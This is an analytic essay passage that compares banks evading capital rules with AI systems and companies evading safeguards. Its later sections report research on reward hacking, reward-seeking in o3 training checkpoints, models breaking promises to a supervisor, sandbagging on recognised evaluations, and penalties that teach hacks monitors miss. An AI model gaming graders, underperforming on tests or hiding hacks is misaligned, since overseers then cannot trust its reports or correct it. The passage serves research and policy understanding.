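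The younger official's sum is correct, but 20 quiet years are weak evidence. If the true chance of a crisis is 4% a year, 20 years will pass without one 44% of the time (0.96 to the power of 20). If the true chance is 2%, this will happen 67% of the time. A quiet 20 years therefore favours the lower figure by only about three to two.

The gap between the two estimates is still large enough to change policy. If a crisis costs 16% of GDP, the median cost to governments in the cases that Calomiris and Jaremski cite, the expected cost is about 0.67% of GDP a year on the longer record and 0.4% on the shorter one. A safeguard that prevented every crisis for 0.5% of GDP a year would therefore be worth the money by the older official's estimate but not by the younger's.

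The younger official might be right to give the earlier crises less weight if the country introduced deposit insurance 20 years ago, because those crises happened under a different system. But 2.5% would then be an estimate of the risk with deposit insurance in place. It would not justify abolishing deposit insurance, because the risk without it could be much higher.

This suggests a rough test for telling a considered revision from forgetting. People who have thought about a rule should be able to explain what danger it was meant to prevent and why that danger is now smaller, or why something else would deal with it better. If they can say only that the rule is expensive and nothing has gone wrong lately, they may be repeating the younger official's mistake.

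### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion. Supporters argued that rules designed for giant banks overburdened medium-sized ones, an argument that does address the purpose of the rules. Dagher, writing on the website ProMarket the week after the Senate vote, saw the bill as part of a wider move towards deregulation during a stock market boom.

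The Federal Reserve then chose to raise the threshold for its closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in 2018, and to give banks just above $100 billion milder standards in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and passed $100 billion in June 2021. Because new rules applied only after a transition period, its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. The bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day.

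The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure seven weeks later. According to its *Executive Summary*, raising the threshold for closer supervision delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17% short in February 2023. Its reported capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower, because it would have had to count losses on some of its bonds. A milder version of the liquidity rule would not have shown a shortfall. The Federal Reserve calculated that in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, the bank had about 102% or 103% of the liquid assets that version required.

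Supervision had become weaker too. Scheduled supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix some of these problems, but it failed before they delivered the agreement.

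Critics replied that poor management and supervision mattered more than the law. Representative Andy Barr argued in *Rep. Barr Slams Revisionist Federal Reserve Report on Silicon Valley Bank* that the Federal Reserve already had every tool it needed. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) made a similar case, that examiners needed to concentrate on banks' core risks and that more rules or tougher supervision would not be enough. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had essentially reviewed themselves, and in a hurry. It considers a later report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general more independent and stresses that the two reports differ in important ways.

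Good evidence supports this reply. The bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 its managers responded by changing the assumptions in their model, and they also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk since 2020 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. An earlier stress test might not have helped either, since the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the harshest scenario in 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

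Bad management looks like the main cause. But the higher thresholds delayed closer supervision, and the drive to reduce burdens made supervisors slower to act, so the critics separate the law from the supervision too neatly. According to the review, nobody can easily divide the blame using a single failure.

The clearest sign of forgetting in this case comes from the Federal Reserve and has little to do with Congress. The Fed acknowledged that many of the problems were not new and echoed the findings of earlier reviews of its supervision. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog points out that these include the Fed's own reviews after 2008. Fed staff had already written down the lessons, but that was not enough to keep the problems from recurring.

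Three years later, officials still disagree about the lessons of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In March 2026 Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, called it "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). The Federal Reserve has hired an outside firm, Starling, to review the failure again. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the purpose is to find the shortcomings in supervision, so the stated focus does not include the 2018 law. Senators had already objected in a February letter (Senate Banking Committee 2026). They noted that Bowman had voted for the earlier deregulation, and worried that the new review would shift the blame away from it. In a second letter, which the committee published in July,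 senators asked the inspector general whether the review was a waste of government money.

### American bank rules in late 2026

US regulators are loosening again, though not in every respect. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to change its stress tests. The Fed will ask for public comment on the scenarios and models every year, and average each bank's results over two years. The Federal Reserve (2026) says it wants more transparency and accountability and less volatile capital requirements. Averaging reduces volatility, but it also delays warnings. If a bank's estimated losses rise from 2% of its assets to 4%, the average rises only to 3% in the first year.

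The final version of the Basel III capital rules is still not in force in the United States. In testimony on 1 December 2026, Bowman said the Federal Reserve expected to finish it shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A 2023 proposal would have raised the main capital requirement by an estimated 16% for the bank holding companies it covered. A 2024 version would have raised it by 9% for the very largest banks, and Bowman gave no new figure.

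Bowman also wants to update the dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's rules every five years, because some have not changed in four decades. This looks like a considered revision, since a fixed dollar threshold covers smaller and smaller banks as prices rise, even though nobody has decided that those banks are dangerous. The rules for deciding which financial firms are important enough to need special supervision have changed direction more quickly. Mehta notes that regulators tightened them in 2023 and proposed partly reversing the change in 2026. Schacht (2026), in *We could be sleepwalking into a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis*, sees deregulation returning together with lax lending standards and opaque new products. That combination would be more worrying than any one of these rule changes.

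### Reversals in AI policy

AI has had no disaster on the scale of 2008, so there has been less to forget. Even so, governments and companies have quickly reversed several safety commitments.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The title of the order that replaced it, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the reason. Calling the rules a barrier leaves open whether the government still needed the test results. By the rough test above, the repeal was not a careful revision of that requirement. It was hardly forgetting either, because Trump's party had campaigned on repealing the order.

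Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, committing to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. A 2026 rewrite dropped the pause commitments. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. This was a considered revision, since it addressed the danger that the pause was meant to reduce. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would be hard, and it was already clear in 2023 that competitors might not pause. Anthropic gave up the commitment because of competition, and remembering the original reasons better would not have changed that.

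The European Union has postponed AI rules that had not yet taken effect. Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* describes a package to simplify the AI Act, introduced in late 2025. By May 2026, lawmakers had agreed to delay the toughest duties for high-risk systems, some of them until 2028. One official reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. If so, a delay is reasonable, and it doesn't show that anyone forgot what the rules had taught them, because the rules had never applied. Paech is more critical, and compares the rush to simplify untested rules to the wishful thinking in finance before 2008. AI systems already in use by the new deadlines are also exempt, so a longer delay lets more systems escape the rules.

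Competition and changes of government seem to explain these reversals better than the story in which people forget a disaster after a long calm, which fits none of them. Electoral incentives play a similar role in the model by Almasi and colleagues. For AI, then, political forgetting is the most pressing kind. Beliefs could become a problem later, because everyone now working on AI has experienced only failures that society survived. If they respond as the investors in Malmendier and Nagel did, that experience will make them bolder than the evidence justifies.

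### Can AI developers store their lessons?

AI developers can prevent at least part of this forgetting. When a loan officer leaves, the bank loses their judgement, but an AI developer can turn a failure into an automatic test that every later model has to pass. Logs of the failure let new staff see exactly what happened. Developers can also add examples of the right behaviour to the training data, so that later models learn from the failure even if everyone who remembers it has resigned.

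Banks kept records, but Berger and Udell argue that lending to small firms depends heavily on "soft" information, such as a manager's character, which is hard to write down. Much of what an AI system does is already text or computer code, so AI developers can store more of what they know than banks could. If forgetting happened mainly because people leave, AI developers should forget far less than banks.

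But stored tests are useful only if people act on the results. Starting in July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress tests. Its managers arranged some extra funding, but too slowly, and they made the tests' assumptions less conservative. An AI company could similarly loosen a test that was holding up a launch.

Staff turnover makes this more likely, since newcomers may not know why a test exists. Suppose that each year an AI company loses a tenth of its staff, like the bank in the earlier example, but doubles in size. After two years, only about 20% of its staff will have been there at the start. The bank grew by only 5% a year, so the share of its staff who had seen the bust would take about ten years to fall that far.

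A new architecture (the basic design of a model) can make old tests irrelevant. A test that looks for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning is of little use on a successor that reasons mostly in a form people can't read. The same can happen when developers give a familiar kind of model new powers. A large collection of tests for harmful answers will reveal little about what the model does once it can run programs and spend money.

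Tests also become less useful when their questions leak into training data, because a model can then pass while still having the fault. Mehta cites evidence that some advanced models can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it, which could hide a dangerous ability. Mehta's proposal for reporting AI risks includes reviewing the reporting categories at least once a year and making emergency changes when a new kind of risk appears.

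The quiet-years problem applies to tests as well, and it could arise much sooner. Suppose a test would catch a serious fault in 4% of new models. A developer that releases a model every month has a 44% chance of going 20 months without the test catching anything. If that happens, the test will look like a waste of time and computing power. Developers can check whether it still works by running it on a saved copy of the model that originally failed, though this shows only that the test can still catch the old fault in the old model. Banks have no equivalent way to check whether a loan officer would still recognise a bad loan.

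## Tracing how innovation gets round the rules

A rule can stop working even while everybody remembers why it exists, because the firms it covers find a way round it. The economist Edward Kane built a theory of bank regulation, the regulatory dialectic, on this observation. Regulators write a rule, firms avoid it, regulators write another to close the gap, and firms start looking for a way round that one. Firms usually use regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or redesigning an activity so that a rule no longer covers it while the risk remains.

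According to BasisPoint Insight's *Regulatory Dialectics And The Purpose Of Financial Regulation*, Kane held that firms avoid a rule faster than regulators respond to the avoidance. If firms need one year and regulators need five, the rule restrains the activity for only one year in six. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), Kane suggested that rapid change widens this gap because firms respond sooner and regulators later. If firms needed six months and regulators six years, the rule would restrain the activity only about 8% of the time.

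### Capped savings accounts and money market funds

In 1933 Congress banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the interest that its member banks paid on savings. In 1966 Congress extended similar caps to savings and loan associations. The caps mattered little while interest rates were low. But by 1980 ordinary savings accounts could pay little more than 5% while Treasury bills paid over 10%, and many households couldn't afford the minimum purchase of Treasury bills.

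Money market funds, which appeared in the early 1970s, pooled small savings to buy government bills and other short-term debt. Savers could withdraw whenever they liked, so a fund worked much like a savings account, but the caps did not apply to it. US law had tried to keep different types of financial firm apart, as Kane described in *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, and it treated the funds as a different type from the firms that offered savings accounts. The funds' assets grew from under $5 billion in 1977 to more than $180 billion at the end of 1981.

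In 1980 Congress passed a law to phase out the caps on deposit interest rates, even though many people had thought them essential to the housing industry (Guenther, 1980). Money market funds remained after the caps were gone, and they had neither capital nor deposit insurance. In September 2008 one of them lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt, investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the US Treasury had to guarantee the funds to stop the run.

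### Loans that left the balance sheet but not the bank

By then, money market funds had also become the main lenders to vehicles that banks set up to hold loans and securities outside their own balance sheets, a newer way for banks to avoid the rules. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied these vehicles in *Securitization without risk transfer*. A typical vehicle bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off, funded them with debt due within 30 days, and sold new debt to repay the old. By July 2007 the vehicles owed about $1.3 trillion, more than the $940 billion of US Treasury bills outstanding.

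Lenders considered this debt safe because the bank behind the vehicle guaranteed it. The amount of capital US regulators required the bank to hold depended on the kind of guarantee. A bank that promised to pay even when the vehicle's loans went bad needed as much capital as if it held the loans itself. A bank that promised only to provide cash when the vehicle could not find new lenders, which bankers called a liquidity guarantee, needed no capital before 2004 and a tenth of the normal amount afterwards.

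The table shows the difference for 100 of loans, assuming a normal requirement of 8 and a bank that holds only the minimum.

| | Held directly | Held through a vehicle with a liquidity guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | 8 | 0.8 |
| Bank's loss if the loans lose 5% of their value | 5 | 5 |
| Capital left after the loss | 3 | None, with 4.2 of the loss uncovered |
| Loans that 8 of capital can support | 100 | 1,000 |

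The bank's loss is the same in both columns because of how banks wrote the guarantees. In principle a liquidity guarantee did not cover loans that had defaulted, but the contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a credit rating or the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The vehicle's debt fell due within weeks, so its lenders could almost always get their money back before the loans counted as defaulted. The bank then had to take over the loans at full price, whatever they were worth.

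Regulators had a chance to stop this after the energy company Enron, which had hidden debts in similar vehicles, collapsed in 2001. The body that sets US accounting standards moved to put the banks' vehicles back on their balance sheets, and the vehicles stopped growing. But in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently excluded these assets from the main capital calculation, apart from the 10% charge. A separate limit on banks' total borrowing could still have restrained the vehicles. Banks got round it by selling outsiders small notes that absorbed the expected losses, which let them take the vehicles off their balance sheets again under the accounting rules. By one estimate the notes covered about 0.1% of the assets. Between September 2004 and July 2007, bank debt of this kind grew from $500 billion to $900 billion.

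Banks might have wanted vehicles for other reasons, so Acharya and colleagues looked for signs that the capital saving attracted them. Banks with less equity for their size made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of the stronger guarantees, which offered lenders nearly the same protection without saving the bank any capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for vehicles, and their banks sponsored none. This is strong evidence about motive, and it also shows that regulators can sometimes close a gap completely for the banks they oversee.

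On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas halted withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that the vehicles paid to borrow overnight jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Their lenders, mainly money market funds, refused to renew their loans, and by December the vehicles' debt had fallen to $833 billion. This was a run much like the one on the small bank described earlier.

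The banks had to honour their guarantees, and no outside lender with a liquidity guarantee lost money. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. Citigroup's vehicles were worth $93 billion at the start of 2007, about the same as its $91 billion of regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion in vehicles and $31 billion of capital, so a 15% loss would have cost it a third of that capital.

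### Banks that measured their own risk

The vehicles moved loans to where the capital rule hardly counted them. A bank can also reduce the capital it must hold without moving its loans, by changing how their risk is measured. Under Basel II, a set of international rules that came into use in Europe from 2007, large banks could estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own models, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Regulators hoped this would match capital to risk more closely than a few broad categories could.

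In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) tested this on detailed German loan data. German banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard calculation. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. If a bank predicted that 2% of its borrowers would default, for example, 2.5% to 3% did.

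A recession could produce such a gap without any gaming, so the comparison between the two groups of loans matters. Loans made under the banks' own models carried lower capital requirements than those under the standard calculation, yet they defaulted more often and banks charged higher interest on them. The banks' lending staff seem to have known about risks that were missing from the numbers the banks gave the regulator.

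Regulators responded in December 2017 by agreeing on a floor, under which the total that a bank calculates with its own models cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. If the standard calculation requires 8 of capital and the bank's model only 4, the bank needs 5.8. This limits what a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but the bank can still save more than a quarter of its capital. The floor also gives the standard calculation more influence, and that calculation has its own loopholes. When one category covers both safe and risky companies, a bank can lend to the risky ones, which pay more interest, while holding the same capital. The response was also slow, since regulators agreed on the floor ten years after banks began using the models, and the European Union is phasing it in until 2030.

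### Lending moves to non-banks

Tougher rules for banks also give an advantage to lenders that aren't banks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, tracks these firms every year. According to its December 2025 report, they held about half of the world's financial assets at the end of 2024, or more than $250 trillion, and grew about twice as fast as banks that year.

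The total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, which have grown for many reasons besides avoiding the rules, such as rising share prices and ageing populations. The Board's narrower measure counts only firms that take bank-like risks, such as borrowing short-term to lend long-term, and comes to a little under a third of the total. This is still a very large amount of bank-like activity outside the main bank rules. Banks lend to many of these firms, so losses could spread back to the banks, as they did from the vehicles.

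### How AI companies can get round rules

An AI company can do something similar when a rule depends on a number. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to measure and roughly matches ability, but the relation between them changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 0.9 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the threshold even if nobody was trying to avoid the rule. A developer can also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a threshold for training does not count.

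A white paper on finance from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that fixed cutoffs tend to attract lobbying and avoidance. The AI Act is less exposed to this than the capital rule was, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. That helps only if officials notice the model and are willing to act.

Rules that apply at release leave a different gap. Mehta points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before release, and that this use is among the least governed parts of AI. It closely resembles the banks' vehicles, because the company and everyone nearby still bear the risk of an accident or theft, but most of the rules don't apply. A company might have good reasons to keep a model internal, such as further testing. But if release brings heavy duties and internal use brings few, companies will probably keep more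 of their most powerful systems internal. Mehta proposes safety buffers for such systems, although developers might adjust the underlying numbers in their own favour, as banks did.

Companies can also choose where they operate. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, so a company could not escape it just by moving a training run abroad. It could still keep its strongest model out of the European market, and the EU would then have little say over that model. Spain and Portugal kept their own banks out of the vehicle business, but this did not protect either country from the wider crisis. A country with strict rules for its own AI developers would be similarly exposed to a dangerous model from elsewhere.

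### How AI models get round their objectives

In all these cases, people look for a gap in a rule. AI models can also exploit gaps in the objectives that developers train them on. Economists would recognise this as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for meeting it.

Acharya and colleagues cite the law to explain why the official capital ratio, which banks had to keep up, had only a weak and statistically uncertain relation to how much a bank used vehicles. Banks were managing the ratio, so it had lost much of its value as a warning. The plain ratio of equity to total assets was much more informative. A bank whose equity ratio was one standard deviation higher had less exposure to vehicles with liquidity guarantees, by about 40% of the average exposure.

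In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so if a program can pass its tests without solving the problem, training will reward that too. This is called reward hacking. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares it to the story of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold also applied to his food and his daughter.

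Reward hacking is common in current models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives everyday examples, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems with the work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports an experiment with four training environments, each with a deliberate loophole, in which models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that some reward hacks have already caused real incidents, including one involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

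A model could learn such tricks one at a time, as unrelated habits. A more worrying possibility is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, whatever its users or developers want. Reward-seeking is hard to tell apart from ordinary good behaviour, because a reward-seeking model acts just like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

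Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They trained versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. One version's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. Another version's documents reversed these preferences. Nobody has a strong reason to care about quotation marks, so if the code follows the grader's preference in both versions, the belief about the grader must be driving it.

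The researchers repeated this with three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested the results on 14 sets of coding tasks. The later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Pairings without the grader, such as users against the EU law, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have increased the model's attention to the grader in particular, rather than to anyone with a preference.

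They also tried it with honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
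|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy kept its promises well when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. It might therefore have got an excellent score on an ordinary honesty test, but the developers would have learned little from that score about how it would behave under a different grader.

The evidence has weak points. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise over training was small and uncertain. The copies came from a run without safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method did reasonably well when the researchers checked it. For instance, on a different model trained to reward-hack, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach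 on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is a much smaller model and may have had far less of this training. More models need to be tested to find out how common the effect is.

### Why a habit can spread when nobody rewards it

Reward-seeking might grow even though no developer intends to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain how. In a simple case, the equation works like this:

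change in a trait's share = (covariance between the trait and the reward) / (average reward)

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the others average 0.4. Suppose each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, a simplification of real training. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives an increase of 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. After ten rounds it reaches about 98%. A trait that starts in only 1% of answers reaches about 37% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. A trait that appears in no answers can't spread, because there is nothing for training to make more common.

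A trait can spread because it is correlated with higher reward, even if it doesn't cause it. In one of the paper's experiments, a toy model's reward depended only on the quality of its actions, and the researchers added a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait spread, and when they correlated it with poor quality instead, it declined. A habit of guessing what the grader wants could spread in the same way if it tends to appear in answers that score well.

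Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking win even when it was very rare at first.

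Suppose a training run has 1,000 tasks. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there could succeed on all 1,000, and so could the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the tasks are split evenly among 50 environments, the trick could succeed on only 20, while the habit could still succeed on all 1,000.

This is awkward for developers, because they usually correct a model that has learned a narrow trick by making its training more varied. That may remove the trick but strengthen the model's broader habit of getting round rules.

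### Where banks and models differ

The comparison with banking works well up to this point. In both fields, something adaptable works against a fixed measure, which becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to track. Researchers also detect the problem in similar ways. Acharya and colleagues compared banks under different capital rules, and Højmark and colleagues compared models with different beliefs about the grader. When behaviour changes along with the rule or the grader, the good behaviour probably depended on being measured. One remedy also applies to both fields. The plain equity ratio remained informative partly because banks had less reason to manage it, and an AI developer can keep a few measures that affect neither the model's training nor staff bonuses.

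The comparison fails on deterrence. If a bank would gain 10 by avoiding a rule and has a 20% chance of being caught, a fine of more than 50 gives it a financial reason to comply. Its managers usually want the bank to survive, too. Fines can be useful against AI companies for the same reasons. But a penalty in training changes the model itself, rather than acting as a possible loss to be weighed against a gain.

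This could make correction far more effective than it is in finance. A fined bank has the same owners and the same reasons to look for the next loophole, whereas training might remove a model's tendency to exploit loopholes. But it might instead leave the tendency in place and change only the model's predictions of what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly earns the same high reward as a well-aligned one, so training does not favour the aligned one. Hu and colleagues warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

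Hu and colleagues have tried a remedy that no bank regulator could copy. When a monitor detects a hack during training, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking while the models still learned the intended task, but they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

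## Comparing the pace of learning with the pace of change

Kane worried that firms get around a rule before regulators can repair it. With AI, the systems also keep improving while developers work on a safeguard, so the finished safeguard may have to work on a much more capable system than the one that failed.

### Growth before the fix arrives

If a fix takes time L, and the ability that matters doubles every D, then

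growth before the fix arrives = 2^(L/D)

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Finance has no standard measure of ability, so this comparison assumes that risky activity doubles every five years. For AI, it assumes that ability doubles every four months. The AI example is a 2026 incident whose report was published 46 days later.

| Case | Time taken (L) | Doubling time (D) | Growth in the meantime |
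|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's collapse to the Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | 5 years | 1.3 times |
| AI incident to published report | 46 days | 4 months | 1.3 times |
| An AI law that takes as long as Dodd-Frank | 22 months | 4 months | 45 times |

By this measure, the report on the AI incident was about as timely as Dodd-Frank. An AI law that took as long to pass as Dodd-Frank would be far less timely. Congress would have to pass it in about six weeks for growth in the meantime to stay within 1.3 times.

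The 46-day figure understates how long AI developers take to learn from a failure, though. A report explains the failure, but the fix may come later. The count should also start when the flaw appears, which may be long before anybody notices it. If the flaw had existed for six months before the incident, ability would have grown about 3.7 times between the flaw's appearance and the report. The time taken to pass Dodd-Frank also understates how long the regulatory response took, because regulators still had to write the law's detailed rules.

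The five-year doubling is a guess, and parts of finance have grown much faster. Between 1977 and the end of 1981, the assets of money market funds doubled roughly every ten months. At that speed, they would have grown more than fourfold during a 22-month wait for a law. Congress eventually phased out the interest caps that the funds avoided, so this case fits the test well. The banks' off-balance-sheet vehicles fit it badly, because slow growth helps only if people want to fix the problem. The vehicles' debt was taking more than three years to double before 2007, so regulators had time to act, but they didn't.

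### What doubles every four months

The AI figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's widely shared plot at four months. It also reports that METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially.

The plot tracks what METR calls the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then has each AI model try the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For one GPT-5 agent, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If that horizon grew 45-fold, it would reach 103 hours, or about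 two and a half working weeks.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. Nobody has shown that a model with 45 times the time horizon is 45 times as dangerous, or that a safeguard becomes 45 times as hard to build.

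Equal multiples of task length need not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, equal multiples were nearly equal steps. Current models can do tasks well over 30 minutes long, so each further doubling is probably a step of similar size.

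The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts in which the person failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Even a 10% error in the doubling time matters over a long lag. It would change the factor of 45 to anything from 32 to 69, but leave the figure for the 46-day report at about 1.3.

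*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluations useful. This is a problem for trial and error, because turning a failure into a good test is a large part of fixing it. If AI speeds up building new models but not designing tests for them, D will shrink faster than L.

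### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that the developer does fix the fault, and the new version gets through 1,000 trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to set an upper limit on p is to find the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

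After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so a system that people use a million times could still fail 3,000 times. To lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

Those trials also have to be independent, and AI trials often aren't. METR's roughly 1,000 runs cover only about 170 different tasks, because it runs each one six times. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR learned little from repeating those tasks. If runs of the same task always agreed, 1,000 safety trials designed this way, all without a failure, would count as only about 170 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 1.8%.

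Still, bank regulators have fewer trials to learn from. Twenty years without a crisis count as only 20 trials, and that record is compatible with a yearly chance of crisis as high as 14%.

The bound no longer holds if the system or its setting changes. A thousand trials without a failure in a chat window give no bound for the same model once it can spend money. Trials of an old model are some evidence about a similar new one, but the formula doesn't measure how much. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a year-old bound applies to a model with an eighth of the current time horizon. If a model can tell that it is being tested, testing and real use are different settings from the start.

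### A new product and a run of good luck

Boz and Mendoza (2014), in *Financial innovation, the discovery of risk, and the U.S. credit crisis*, built a model of people who have to learn how risky a new financial product is. There are good times, when households can borrow a lot against their land, and bad times, when they can borrow less. Nobody knows how long the good times last, because the product is new. People estimate it by counting:

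estimated chance that good times continue = times they continued / (times they continued + times they ended)

In the paper's illustration, the true chance that good times continue is 95% per period. People start with almost no evidence, which the model represents as a tenth of an observation for each outcome, so their first estimate is 50%. After one good period, their estimate rises to 1.1/1.2, or about 92%. After 30 good periods in a row, it is above 99%, so they think the chance of the good times ending is below 1% per period when it is really 5%.

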